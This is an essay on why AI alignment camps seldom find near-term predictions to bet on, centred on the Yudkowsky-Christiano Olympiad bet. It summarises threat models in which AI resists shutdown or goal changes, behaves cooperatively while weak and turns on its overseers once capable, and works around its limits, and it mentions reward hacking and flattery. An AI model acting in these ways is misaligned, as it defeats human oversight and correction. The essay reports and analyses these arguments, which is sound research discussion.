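# Why AI alignment camps rarely find predictions to bet on: different regimes, uninformative evidence, differing priors or incommensurable theories

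## What a bet between two theories requires

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. People who follow it closely disagree about how hard that will be once AI exceeds human ability. Some put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent, and others think it remote. Despite this gap, they have seldom found disagreements about the next few years to bet on. They lack discriminating predictions, which are forecasts of observable events that two theories give clearly different probabilities.

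### The camps

The camps have no settled names. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, calls two of them "Poets" and "Prosers". Plainer labels are pessimists, gradualists and sceptics.

Pessimists expect superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every kind of mental work, to be disastrous by default. Their best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* argues roughly as follows. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles, including people who might switch it off or change that goal. Current training methods shape behaviour but give developers no reliable way to set or check the underlying goals, so those goals will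 probably be wrong. Many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems, so developers must solve them on the first critical try. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Pessimists commit to much less about the years before that. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of written comments and live chat, Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He compared AI to a nuclear pile, which does little when each fission causes an average of 0.999 more, but has a runaway chain reaction at 1.001. A December 2025 review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in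 overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Only the third is clearly about events that both sides could bet on and still be alive to settle.

Gradualists also take the danger seriously, but they expect AI's power and effects to grow along continuous trends. Their usual representative is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this could look like an abrupt coup. He also agreed that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before it.

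Christiano's picture of the path differs more. He expects an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before one that is great at it, so AI will first double the speed of AI research, then perhaps double it again in six months, then in three. His best-known forecast is that world output will double within some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, roughly five times the 3 to 4 per cent he took as the current rate. Though a gradualist, he still gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, the sudden passage from modest AI to overwhelming AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

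Sceptics think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) present the view of the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They see a long continuum between powerless AI and AI that could seize the world, with Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it is hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through that middle stretch, where developers will notice problems and correct them, much as OpenAI made its models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by fixing faults version after version. The future risks they find most plausible already have precedents, such as flattery of users and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure.

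Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and most who have taken part in studies of AI risk are sceptics. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one such study, which brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century.

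### Why people want a bet

Almost anyone can explain an event after it happens, and much of the irritation between the camps comes from such explanations. Christiano complained that if the last twenty years had really supplied evidence for Yudkowsky's intuitions, Yudkowsky should be able to state predictions that systematically beat those of people without those intuitions. Christiano had already argued in the 2021 exchange that anyone who plans to claim later that events proved him right must say something in advance about what he expects. Barnett and colleagues go further, calling a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields predictions only about future superintelligence and no testable ones about earlier systems.

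A bet answers these complaints because the parties have to fix the wording, the date and the odds before they know the outcome. It also discourages exaggeration. Someone who claims to be 90 per cent sure of an event should be willing to pay 85 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it happens. If he privately thinks the chances are even, he expects to lose 35 cents on the contract and will probably decline.

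Two sides can settle a disagreement honestly without betting. Christiano gives the example of two mathematicians who have opposite hunches about a theorem, both based on years of proving similar ones, and who should settle the question by the ordinary rules of proof. But when one side claims that experience of the world supports its way of thinking, he wants either predictions or much more careful arguments, and such arguments have been slow to persuade anyone.

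### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Let H be some hypothesis in dispute, for instance that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. A person's *prior* for H is the probability she gives it before a particular piece of evidence arrives. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if H is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is simplest in the form of odds, in which a probability of 0.2 becomes odds of 1 to 4:

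posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × likelihood ratio

Someone whose prior for H is 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. If she observes an event that had probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 9, so her odds become 9 to 9 and her probability for H rises to 0.5. If the event had been nearly as likely either way, say 0.55 against 0.45, the ratio would have been about 1.2 and her probability would have risen only to 0.12.

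A bet requires the reverse step, from a belief about H to a forecast of a future event E. Suppose two people have priors p and q for H but agree that E has probability a if H is true and b if H is false. Each person's forecast is then an average of a and b, weighted by their confidence in H.

First person's forecast of E = pa + (1 − p)b

Second person's forecast of E = qa + (1 − q)b

Subtract the second line from the first. The lone b's cancel, which leaves (p − q)a − (p − q)b, and so:

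difference between the forecasts = (p − q)(a − b)

The gap between the two forecasts equals the gap between the priors times the gap between the likelihoods. The table below applies this to a pessimist with p = 0.9 and a sceptic with q = 0.1. The last column gives the profit each expects, by his own forecast, if the pessimist buys a contract from the sceptic for $50 that pays $100 if E happens.

| a | b | Pessimist's forecast | Sceptic's forecast | Gap | Profit each expects |
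|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 64 points | $32 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 54% | 46% | 8 points | $4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | none | $0 |

Differing priors cannot be the whole explanation for the scarcity of bets. By the identity, a wider gap in priors makes two people disagree more about any event for which a and b differ. On the event in the top row, two people with priors of 0.6 and 0.4 differ by 16 points, and two people with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 differ by 64. When a and b differ, the two people give the event the same probability only if p equals q, and then they don't disagree about H. If a pessimist and a sceptic search for a long time and find nothing to bet on, then either a and b are close for every event they have considered, or one of the identity's assumptions does not hold.

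Many weak questions are a poor substitute for one strong question. Statisticians often measure the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms add up across independent events. On that measure, if two theories give an event probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it takes about 88 such independent events to supply, on average, as much evidence as a single event to which they give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Convergence theorems show that under certain conditions people with different priors will come to agree in the long run, but if the questions are weak, agreement takes a very large number of them.

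### When the two sides do not share a and b

The identity's most fragile assumption is that both people accept the same a and b. One reason they might not is that "H is false" covers both a world in which AI is dangerous but developers gradually avert the danger and a world in which AI was never very dangerous. Suppose E has probability 0.7 in the first world and 0.2 in the second. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, given that H is false, gets b = 0.45. Someone who favours the first by nine to one gets b = 0.65. A gradualist and a sceptic could therefore both reject H and still disagree about which of these worlds is likelier, and so about b.

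The holder of a theory may also reject the value of a that his critics assign to it. Suppose the sceptic gives H a probability of 10 per cent and the pessimist gives it 90. The sceptic believes that a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so he forecasts E at 18 per cent, while the pessimist thinks E has an even chance whether H is true or not. Their forecasts differ by 32 points, so they can bet, but the result won't change the pessimist's view of H. If E fails to happen, the sceptic's probability for H falls to about 1 per cent, while the pessimist loses the bet and stays at 90. If the pessimist had instead put E at 18 per cent either way, the forecasts would have matched by coincidence and there would have been no bet, even though the two disagreed about what E would show.

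### How a bet can fail

Each obstacle in the table below would leave different evidence in what the two sides wrote and bet. The last column gives a remark or dispute that fits each obstacle, though this doesn't prove that the obstacle is what made a bet hard to find.

| How the bet fails | Trace it would leave | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is silent on E, so its holder has to borrow a forecast from somewhere else | The holder counts very different outcomes as compatible with the theory and will not name one that would surprise him | In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky thought he could not be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two |
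| Both theories give E the same probability (a = b) | Both sides offer numbers readily, and the numbers match | Christiano found that the core dispute "doesn't seem to lead to many prediction differences in advance" |
| The parties disagree about a and b | They may bet, but afterwards they dispute what the outcome showed | Barnett and colleagues count it against the pessimists that people rarely catch chatbots plotting; Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly gives little evidence by sounding friendly |
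| The parties cannot describe E in shared terms | Talks stall on wording, or on whether some past event already qualifies | Yudkowsky objected that a forecast about AI taking over AI research was "not written in Eliezer-language" |
| The bet is not worth the trouble | The two sides publish different numbers and still stake nothing | Christiano, proposing a bet on 10 per cent world growth in a year, conceded to Yudkowsky that "you don't get to win until doom" |

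The last row covers several ordinary obstacles. With a gap of 8 points, each side expects to make $4 on a $100 contract, which is hardly enough to justify an evening spent on the wording. Even a large gap may not lead to a bet if the money arrives when nobody can spend it. A pessimist who buys a contract on extinction itself cannot collect even if he is right, so we can't infer his beliefs from the price he is willing to pay.

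The absence of bets fits every row equally well, and the first two rows are easy to confuse even when both parties have given numbers. A pessimist whose theory makes no prediction about E will probably base his forecast on the same trend lines as everyone else, so it will match the sceptic's just as it would if the two theories agreed. Asking each side how likely E is if they are right, and how likely it is if their opponent is right, separates the cases. Someone whose theory makes no prediction about E will struggle with the first question. Two people whose theories agree about E will answer both questions with about the same figure, and two people who disagree about a and b will find that out before they bet.

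## The bets that were tried, and the ordinary reasons there were few

Yudkowsky and Christiano made the best-documented attempt to find a prediction that would distinguish their views. They spent much of the autumn of 2021 on it, first in live chats and then in a long public comment thread, and agreed on a single bet.

### The search for a question

The search for bets grew out of a dispute over Yudkowsky's claim that events kept surprising people who reasoned like Christiano. His favourite example was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a transcript of chats from September 2021, Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's best Go program was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then, after recalculating, about ten. He still didn't think it resembled the leap Yudkowsky expected from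 AI, because few people had worked hard on Go before. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen the measure in hindsight to make the trend look smooth, and Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014.

Christiano then asked for a forecast. He was happy for Yudkowsky to conclude that AI would differ from every earlier technology, but he wanted some sign of the difference that they could check "before-end-of-days".

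Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to do this in another of the chats, transcribed in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Christiano and Yudkowsky would bet on how many of a basket of benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, would rise above the trend linking a model's size to its score within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but predicted that it would fail, because he and Christiano would both estimate the odds from the data and each would claim the existing trend as his own. He also trusted a trend more once someone had a benchmark for it, partly because developers work towards the test. He was more interested in questions on which Christiano would bet against superforecasters, who in his view had got AlphaGo wrong.

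In November Christiano publicly offered to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky answered that he expected business as usual until the world began to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the world ended smoothly, so for the near term both would extrapolate "straight lines while those are available". He added that they cared about different things, and that he had never tried to become an expert on how much money goes into Intel. Christiano allowed that they might expect the same things over the next few years, but said that in that case Yudkowsky couldn't claim credit for predicting them afterwards.

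Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed possible bets. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to twofold than tenfold. Yudkowsky thought the number of users could jump suddenly but had little idea what the revenue would be. He guessed that romantic chatbots would bring in $1 billion a year before AI could drive a car to any destination, though it wouldn't have surprised him to hear that they had already passed that figure in China. Christiano was willing to disagree about either market, but said that "wouldn't be especially surprised" was too vague to bet against.

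Economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet, because Yudkowsky expected output to stay on trend until the end, with regulation and slow adoption limiting the effect of weaker AI. He named three things he thought likelier in Christiano's world than in his own: a four-year doubling of the world economy, $10 trillion spent on training one AI model, and ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until humanity had already faced the danger of misalignment. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave a 25 per cent chance to four consecutive years of real growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But, as with Christiano's earlier growth proposal, Yudkowsky could hardly win a bet on this before doom.

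The remaining candidate was theorem proving, where Yudkowsky thought he might be the more optimistic of the two, at least about impressive demonstrations with no commercial value. The natural test was the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six problems over two days. The IMO Grand Challenge was to build an AI system that could win a gold medal under contest conditions. Christiano thought that was well over five years away. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him at all if the challenge was met in 2024, and Christiano gave that a probability of about 1 per cent.

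Someone else in the thread then mentioned that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave the challenge about an 8 per cent chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his probability was at least 16 per cent. He later said he had seen a forecast that looked wrong and doubled it, so the number came from a hunch about mathematics software and not from his theory of how AI would take off. Christiano raised his own figure to 2 per cent and then to just under 4 for the end of 2025. He settled on 8 after going through past exam papers and finding how often four solved problems out of six were enough for gold.

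### The Olympiad bet

Christiano set out the terms in February 2022. He gave a probability of less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent, that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the challenge's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Both dropped the challenge's requirement that the developers publish the system's code. Christiano also gave less than 4 per cent to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally number six, but Yudkowsky never gave a figure for that. Silver or bronze would not count. The stake was "epistemic credit", measured in bits, where one bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 per cent, so Yudkowsky would earn one bit if an AI won gold (0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2), and Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit if none did (0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1).

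In 2024 a specialised Google system scored 28 points out of 42, a silver. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained on Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, how he would judge the bet. The AI had to reach gold on fully correct answers alone, with 4.5 hours for each day's problems. A company could grade its own proofs if the result looked defensible. It could not make a hundred attempts and report the best, unless the system itself chose the best by a fixed rule. If the company made its attempt within a week of the contest, he would assume it hadn't adjusted the system after seeing the problems. The market then stood at 45 per cent.

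OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the International Math Olympiad on 19 July, and Google did so on 21 July. Each had an experimental language model that solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Three former medallists graded its proofs. Google worked with the organisers, whose own coordinators graded its answers.

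By those accounts, the systems met the terms. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the mathematician Terence Tao refused to comment on results whose method the companies hadn't disclosed beforehand, because a team can do far better if it tries many times, submits only its best answer or quietly withdraws after failing. His worry applies mostly to OpenAI, and Google's result alone would have been enough to meet the terms. The market needed an acknowledgement from only one of the two men, and a comment under Christiano's post records that it resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

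Just before the contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He attributed his very low first numbers to a different mistake, overrating the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew. He also noted that Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most. Yudkowsky had left the definition to Christiano. Early in the thread, Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which might have let a system try the 2025 paper months later. Christiano said he would have given that version 10 per cent, but that the difference didn't matter after the July results.

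### What the result is worth

If only their forecasts matter, a reader who gave the two men equal credence beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Christiano first advised observers to adjust their weights this way, but withdrew the advice after a commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05. Each man had thought about the question for a few hours at most, so the bet mainly compared two quick guesses. Christiano had already said he expected the result to be "mostly noise", though "not nothing".

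He had listed his reasons for thinking the question was a weak test. He had never worked on theorem proving, there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and the field had attracted too little money to test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded areas. He also believed most people in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16 per cent. That made him uneasy, because he would have liked Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

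Christiano's announced reaction to a gold shows how weakly it was linked to the larger dispute. He said that a gold would raise his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from about 30 to 50 per cent. Since he gave a gold 8 per cent, that reaction implies a probability of about 13 per cent if takeoff will be hard and about 6 per cent if it won't. By his estimates, then, a gold was unlikely under either theory, and someone certain of a hard takeoff would have given it about 13 per cent, not far from Yudkowsky's figure. If no AI had won a gold, Christiano's 30 per cent would have fallen only to about 28.

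The 2025 exam also happened to suit machines. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one 50. Only one other exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and Google's 2024 system had already solved a problem rated 40. Christiano had allowed for an easy exam when he set his 8 per cent, since four contests gave an AI four chances of one, and he warned that he would update less if the hardest problem stayed unsolved. Epoch AI's complaint, however, concerns progress in the months before July 2025. Compared with what people expected in 2021, five complete proofs in ordinary language were a large surprise, and participants in a forecasting tournament had also thought a gold unlikely.

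More bets of this kind would have helped, though slowly. Before settling on his final figure, Christiano considered eight bets on events to which he gave 4 per cent each and Yudkowsky gave 12. If none of the eight events happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happened, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 3 × (0.88 ÷ 0.96)⁷, or about 1.6. The table also shows how often each outcome would occur, assuming the events are independent.

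| Events that happen | Chance if 4% is right | Chance if 12% is right | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 36.0% | Christiano by 2.0 |
| One | 24.0% | 39.2% | Yudkowsky by 1.6 |
| Two or more | 3.8% | 24.8% | Yudkowsky by 6.5 |

Even if Yudkowsky's numbers were exactly right, the eight bets would favour Christiano more than a third of the time.

### Who was unwilling to bet

People who read the exchange give opposite accounts of it. According to one, Yudkowsky wouldn't bet. Christiano let him choose the subject and he still produced almost nothing, which suggests that his theory doesn't limit what he expects to see before the end. Christiano has said he made the offer out of frustration, because he kept hearing that reality surprised people like him, thought this was nonsense and wanted a chance to show it.

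Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was the one who kept proposing a workable bet. He claimed to know where AI would end up better than how it would get there, much as a physicist could have foreseen a Moon landing without knowing its date. They argue that Christiano, who claimed to know much about the path, should have listed concrete predictions, and that Yudkowsky would have bet against the list as a whole because he expected more surprises. They also point to the hours Yudkowsky spent trying to turn the disagreement into questions. Critics answer that this plan required only Christiano to commit himself, while Yudkowsky judged him by an unstated standard.

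Christiano proposed a fairer version in the thread. They would find five startling events to which Yudkowsky gave a 20 per cent chance and Christiano gave 5. If none happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.8)⁵, or about 2.4, which is more than the Olympiad result gave Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky never supplied the five events, but he did name the only topic that worked, and Christiano did not write the long list of predictions that Yudkowsky wanted. Christiano also granted that betting might be a poor use of their time, and that if they agreed to disagree, he had been wrong to claim the high ground.

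The record supports the critics on one point. Christiano gave figures for translation revenue, growth and mathematics, and linked them all to his view of how AI develops. Yudkowsky gave only one comparable figure, which he got by doubling someone else's forecast.

### Other bets

Other people have bet money on AI, mostly on how fast it will improve. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a 2023 bet with Michael Vassar, a former president of the organisation that became MIRI. Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. AI won gold in 2025, well before the deadline. Vassar's connection with MIRI makes it hard to read this as a bet between sceptics and pessimists. He had asked at the outset how winning such a bet could change people's minds.

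Two future founders of Mechanize came closer to a bet between camps. In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly what people can. They thought some in the AI safety community were exaggerating how soon it would come, and they offered to bet against a set of milestones. Two people accepted, and by the end of 2023 both Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded. Their loss was evidence about the speed of progress, but the bet did not cover whether fast progress would end badly. They did not become pessimists, and in 2025 they co-wrote the essay that called the pessimists' theory unfalsifiable.

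A larger bet is still open. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks success is more than about 91 per cent likely, while Marcus could accept even if he thought it 90 per cent likely. Again they disagree about speed, and Marcus often advocates regulating AI.

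### What betting costs

Perhaps the camps do expect different things but find it too much work to set up bets on them. The Olympiad had an official scoring system and a fixed date, yet the two men still left it unclear whether a late attempt counted. Traders on Manifold argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper after the event, until Christiano ruled that he would judge by the 2025 contest. A question such as whether AI has begun to deceive its developers has no official judges or set date.

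The loser of a bet may lose more reputation than the winner gains. Christiano thought there was a good chance that betting would hurt both his and Yudkowsky's reputations, because it is easier to taunt someone for a mistake than to gloat about a win. Suppose a winner gains one unit of reputation and a loser loses L units. In the last section's example, a pessimist and a sceptic who each thought themselves 54 per cent likely to win would both refuse to bet once L passed about 1.2. If each thought themselves 82 per cent likely to win, they would accept until L reached about 4.6. Embarrassment can therefore easily stop a bet when the two sides' predictions are close, but it has to be much greater to stop one when they are far apart.

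Long waits also discourage bets. One trader who thought the Olympiad market was badly overpriced complained that betting against it would tie up his play money for years. Over decades, the interest that real money could have earned elsewhere can exceed the bet's expected profit, and the loser may refuse to pay.

Winnings would be worthless after a catastrophe, but a pessimist can take the money in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who regularly bets on his opinions, paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. That is interest of about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If we ignore interest, Yudkowsky should expect to gain only if he puts the chance of that catastrophe above 50 per cent. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2 per cent above inflation, the threshold falls to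 about 35 per cent. Someone who wanted a loan might accept the same terms while thinking catastrophe much less likely, so the terms are only rough evidence of what Yudkowsky believes.

Prepayment would also have solved the main problem with the growth bet. Christiano could have paid Yudkowsky $15 upfront in exchange for a promise of $100, adjusted for inflation, if four years of rapid growth came before 2045. Yudkowsky could have spent the $15 long before any catastrophe. But neither would have learned much for years, and if the world had ended first, nobody would have been left to count that as evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

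The no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, gives a more surprising reason to expect few bets. Suppose traders share a prior and have already made every exchange that suits their needs, such as buying insurance, and each then receives some private information. If everyone knows that everyone is willing to accept a further trade, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, then nobody expects to gain from the trade, and traders who dislike risk won't make it. This is because an offer to bet is evidence. If you are eager to sell me a contract at 50 cents, you have probably seen something that makes it worth less, so I should lower my own estimate. Once each of us has allowed for the other's eagerness, there is no price at which we both expect a profit.

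In 2021 Yudkowsky said that hearing Christiano's 1 per cent had probably moved his considered estimate towards it, and Christiano listed adverse selection, the risk that an opponent picks the topic on which you are wrong, among the hazards of betting. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior who know each other's current probabilities, and know that they know them, must hold the same probability. But the camps know how far apart their figures for extinction are, so they don't meet the theorem's conditions, and differing priors leave room for bets.

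### Forecasts without stakes

The practical problems of betting money were probably not the main obstacle to near-term bets. If they were, the camps would publish different numbers about the next few years and then decline to back them with money, which is roughly what they do for the distant future. In the 2021 exchange, the Olympiad bet had no cash stake, and neither did most of the others they discussed, so Yudkowsky only had to name a probability, without worrying about spending his winnings or collecting a debt. Christiano reports that they also looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but failed to find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

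Forecasts without stakes still take work and can still embarrass the forecaster. That probably explains the failure on translation and chatbots, where neither man had looked up the current figures, but it doesn't explain why the basket of benchmarks came to nothing. In the exchange with Cotra that Christiano and colleagues transcribed, she said that if legwork was the only problem, they could find someone else to choose the benchmarks. Yudkowsky objected that he and Christiano would consult the same data and arrive at the same forecast. Embarrassment doesn't convincingly explain the failure either, since Yudkowsky was already telling the public that AI would probably kill everyone, and a wrong guess about a benchmark would have hurt his reputation very little by comparison.

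## The view that the theories describe different levels of capability

Yudkowsky is close to certain of how AI development will end, but he had almost no forecasts of his own for the years before then. His defenders say his theory concerns AI above a level of ability that no system has reached, so it gives him no reason to depart from the usual forecasts about weaker systems. Sceptics draw their evidence from those weaker systems. If the defenders are right, his theory and the sceptics' theory could both fit everything seen so far, and a bet on next year's models would test neither.

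### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares put this idea at the centre of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the development of superintelligence into the periods before and after a gap. Before the gap, the AI can't kill everyone, and it can't resist when developers change its goals. After the gap, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Each period is a capability regime, a range of AI ability within which a theory claims to hold. Engineers must do all their work on the AI's goals in the first regime, and that work must hold in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote and attack.

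The gap would not matter if an AI behaved the same way on both sides of it. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives a reason to doubt that it would. Researchers can safely experiment only on AIs that would not kill everyone if something went wrong. If such an AI reasons correctly, it will conclude that it can't defeat the researchers, so even a hostile one has reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion. The borrower may be the same person and no cleverer the second time, but he can tell that only the billion is worth stealing.

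### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), argues that good goals trained into an AI while it is weak will not last. He expects some team eventually to build an AI whose abilities extend to fields far from its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. He calls this a "sharp left turn". He predicts that the AI's alignment will not extend with its abilities, so the limits its developers trained into it, such as letting them switch it off, will fail at about the time it becomes dangerous.

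His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but apes couldn't reason about genes, so it worked by giving them hunger and a sex drive. When humans became clever enough to reason about genes, they invented condoms rather than eating and having sex for the sake of their genes.

Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, because those lessons follow from a simple logical structure, much as the facts about adding apples follow from arithmetic. Further training therefore tends to pull a system towards accurate thinking and good planning. Nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers prefer, since accurate thinking serves almost any goal. Most goals also give an AI a reason to stop people switching it off, so a more capable AI will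 tend to work around the limits people place on it.

Christiano considers natural selection a weak analogy because developers can shape training on purpose, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, these traits would quite likely hold across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond present human ability. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the argument, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Evolution is a single case with no supervisor, so it is better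 evidence about AIs left to train themselves than about AIs under constant correction.

### Confidence about the end without a path

Soares gives no date for the sharp left turn. He and Yudkowsky treat this as a strength, distinguishing easy calls, which concern where things end up, from hard calls, which concern how they get there. As Adler notes in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new method or how exactly it would kill people. *Resources for Part II*, the book's online notes on its extinction story, says that each choice in such a story can be plausible while the whole is very unlikely. A story of ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has only about an 11 per cent chance of being right. But the notes add that many different stories can end the same way.

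The book's physical example, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can predict where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but the cube will melt. We can also calculate the final temperature. If someone drops 20 grams of ice at 0°C into 200 grams of water at 80°C in an insulated cup, melting the ice takes about 6,700 joules, and because energy is conserved, the water must finish at about 65°C. Stirring and the shape of the cube affect only how long this takes.

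A theory about only the end state leaves a equal to b, in the first section's terms, for every event before the end. Its holder has no bet to offer on those events, however confident he is, and he can't count them as evidence for his theory, because each has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Soares expects the objection that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He replies that he is listing in advance some findings he wouldn't count against it, such as a language model's skill at answering moral questions, rather than promising to ignore evidence. He expects AIs to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn and thinks this will create false confidence. Sceptics also expect the improvement, so seeing it wouldn't show which side is right. Soares admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient.

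He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AIs pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he can't define those levels beforehand and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them, so nobody could write a bet on them.

Some pessimists draw the boundary between kinds of AI rather than levels of capability. *Foom & Doom 1* concerns a future kind that would replace today's language models, and estimates that taking it from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence might need between 0 and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, people and AIs put in millions of person-years. If the smaller estimate is right, nobody would deploy the new AI, even inside a company, before it took over, so there would be no commercial record to forecast. But the theory would turn out to be about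 the wrong kind of AI if a descendant of today's language models became superintelligent after years of public use.

### Christiano's link to the near term

Christiano thinks beliefs about advanced AI must affect expectations for the near term. He expects the power of AI to grow along trends, so his view of the dangerous period implies something about revenue and research speed in the years before it. In terms of revenue, the slow-takeoff view is that general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive.

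His argument about self-improvement shows how such a link works. Progress in AI comes partly from human researchers and partly from AI. If AI's contribution grows smoothly from almost nothing, at some point it will equal the human contribution, and total progress will be twice what people could achieve alone. That is fast, but far less than a thousandfold leap. Before then, people should see AI doing a tenth of the work and later a third. Anyone who expects a leap has to explain how AI's contribution could far exceed the human one without first matching it.

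Yudkowsky answered in the 2021 exchange that above some level of capability things go very fast, as they did when humans evolved from earlier hominids. He thought that asking about effects at lower levels was like asking how much *Homo erectus* would contribute to global warming. Christiano granted that a model could produce such a jump, but wanted Yudkowsky to supply that model.

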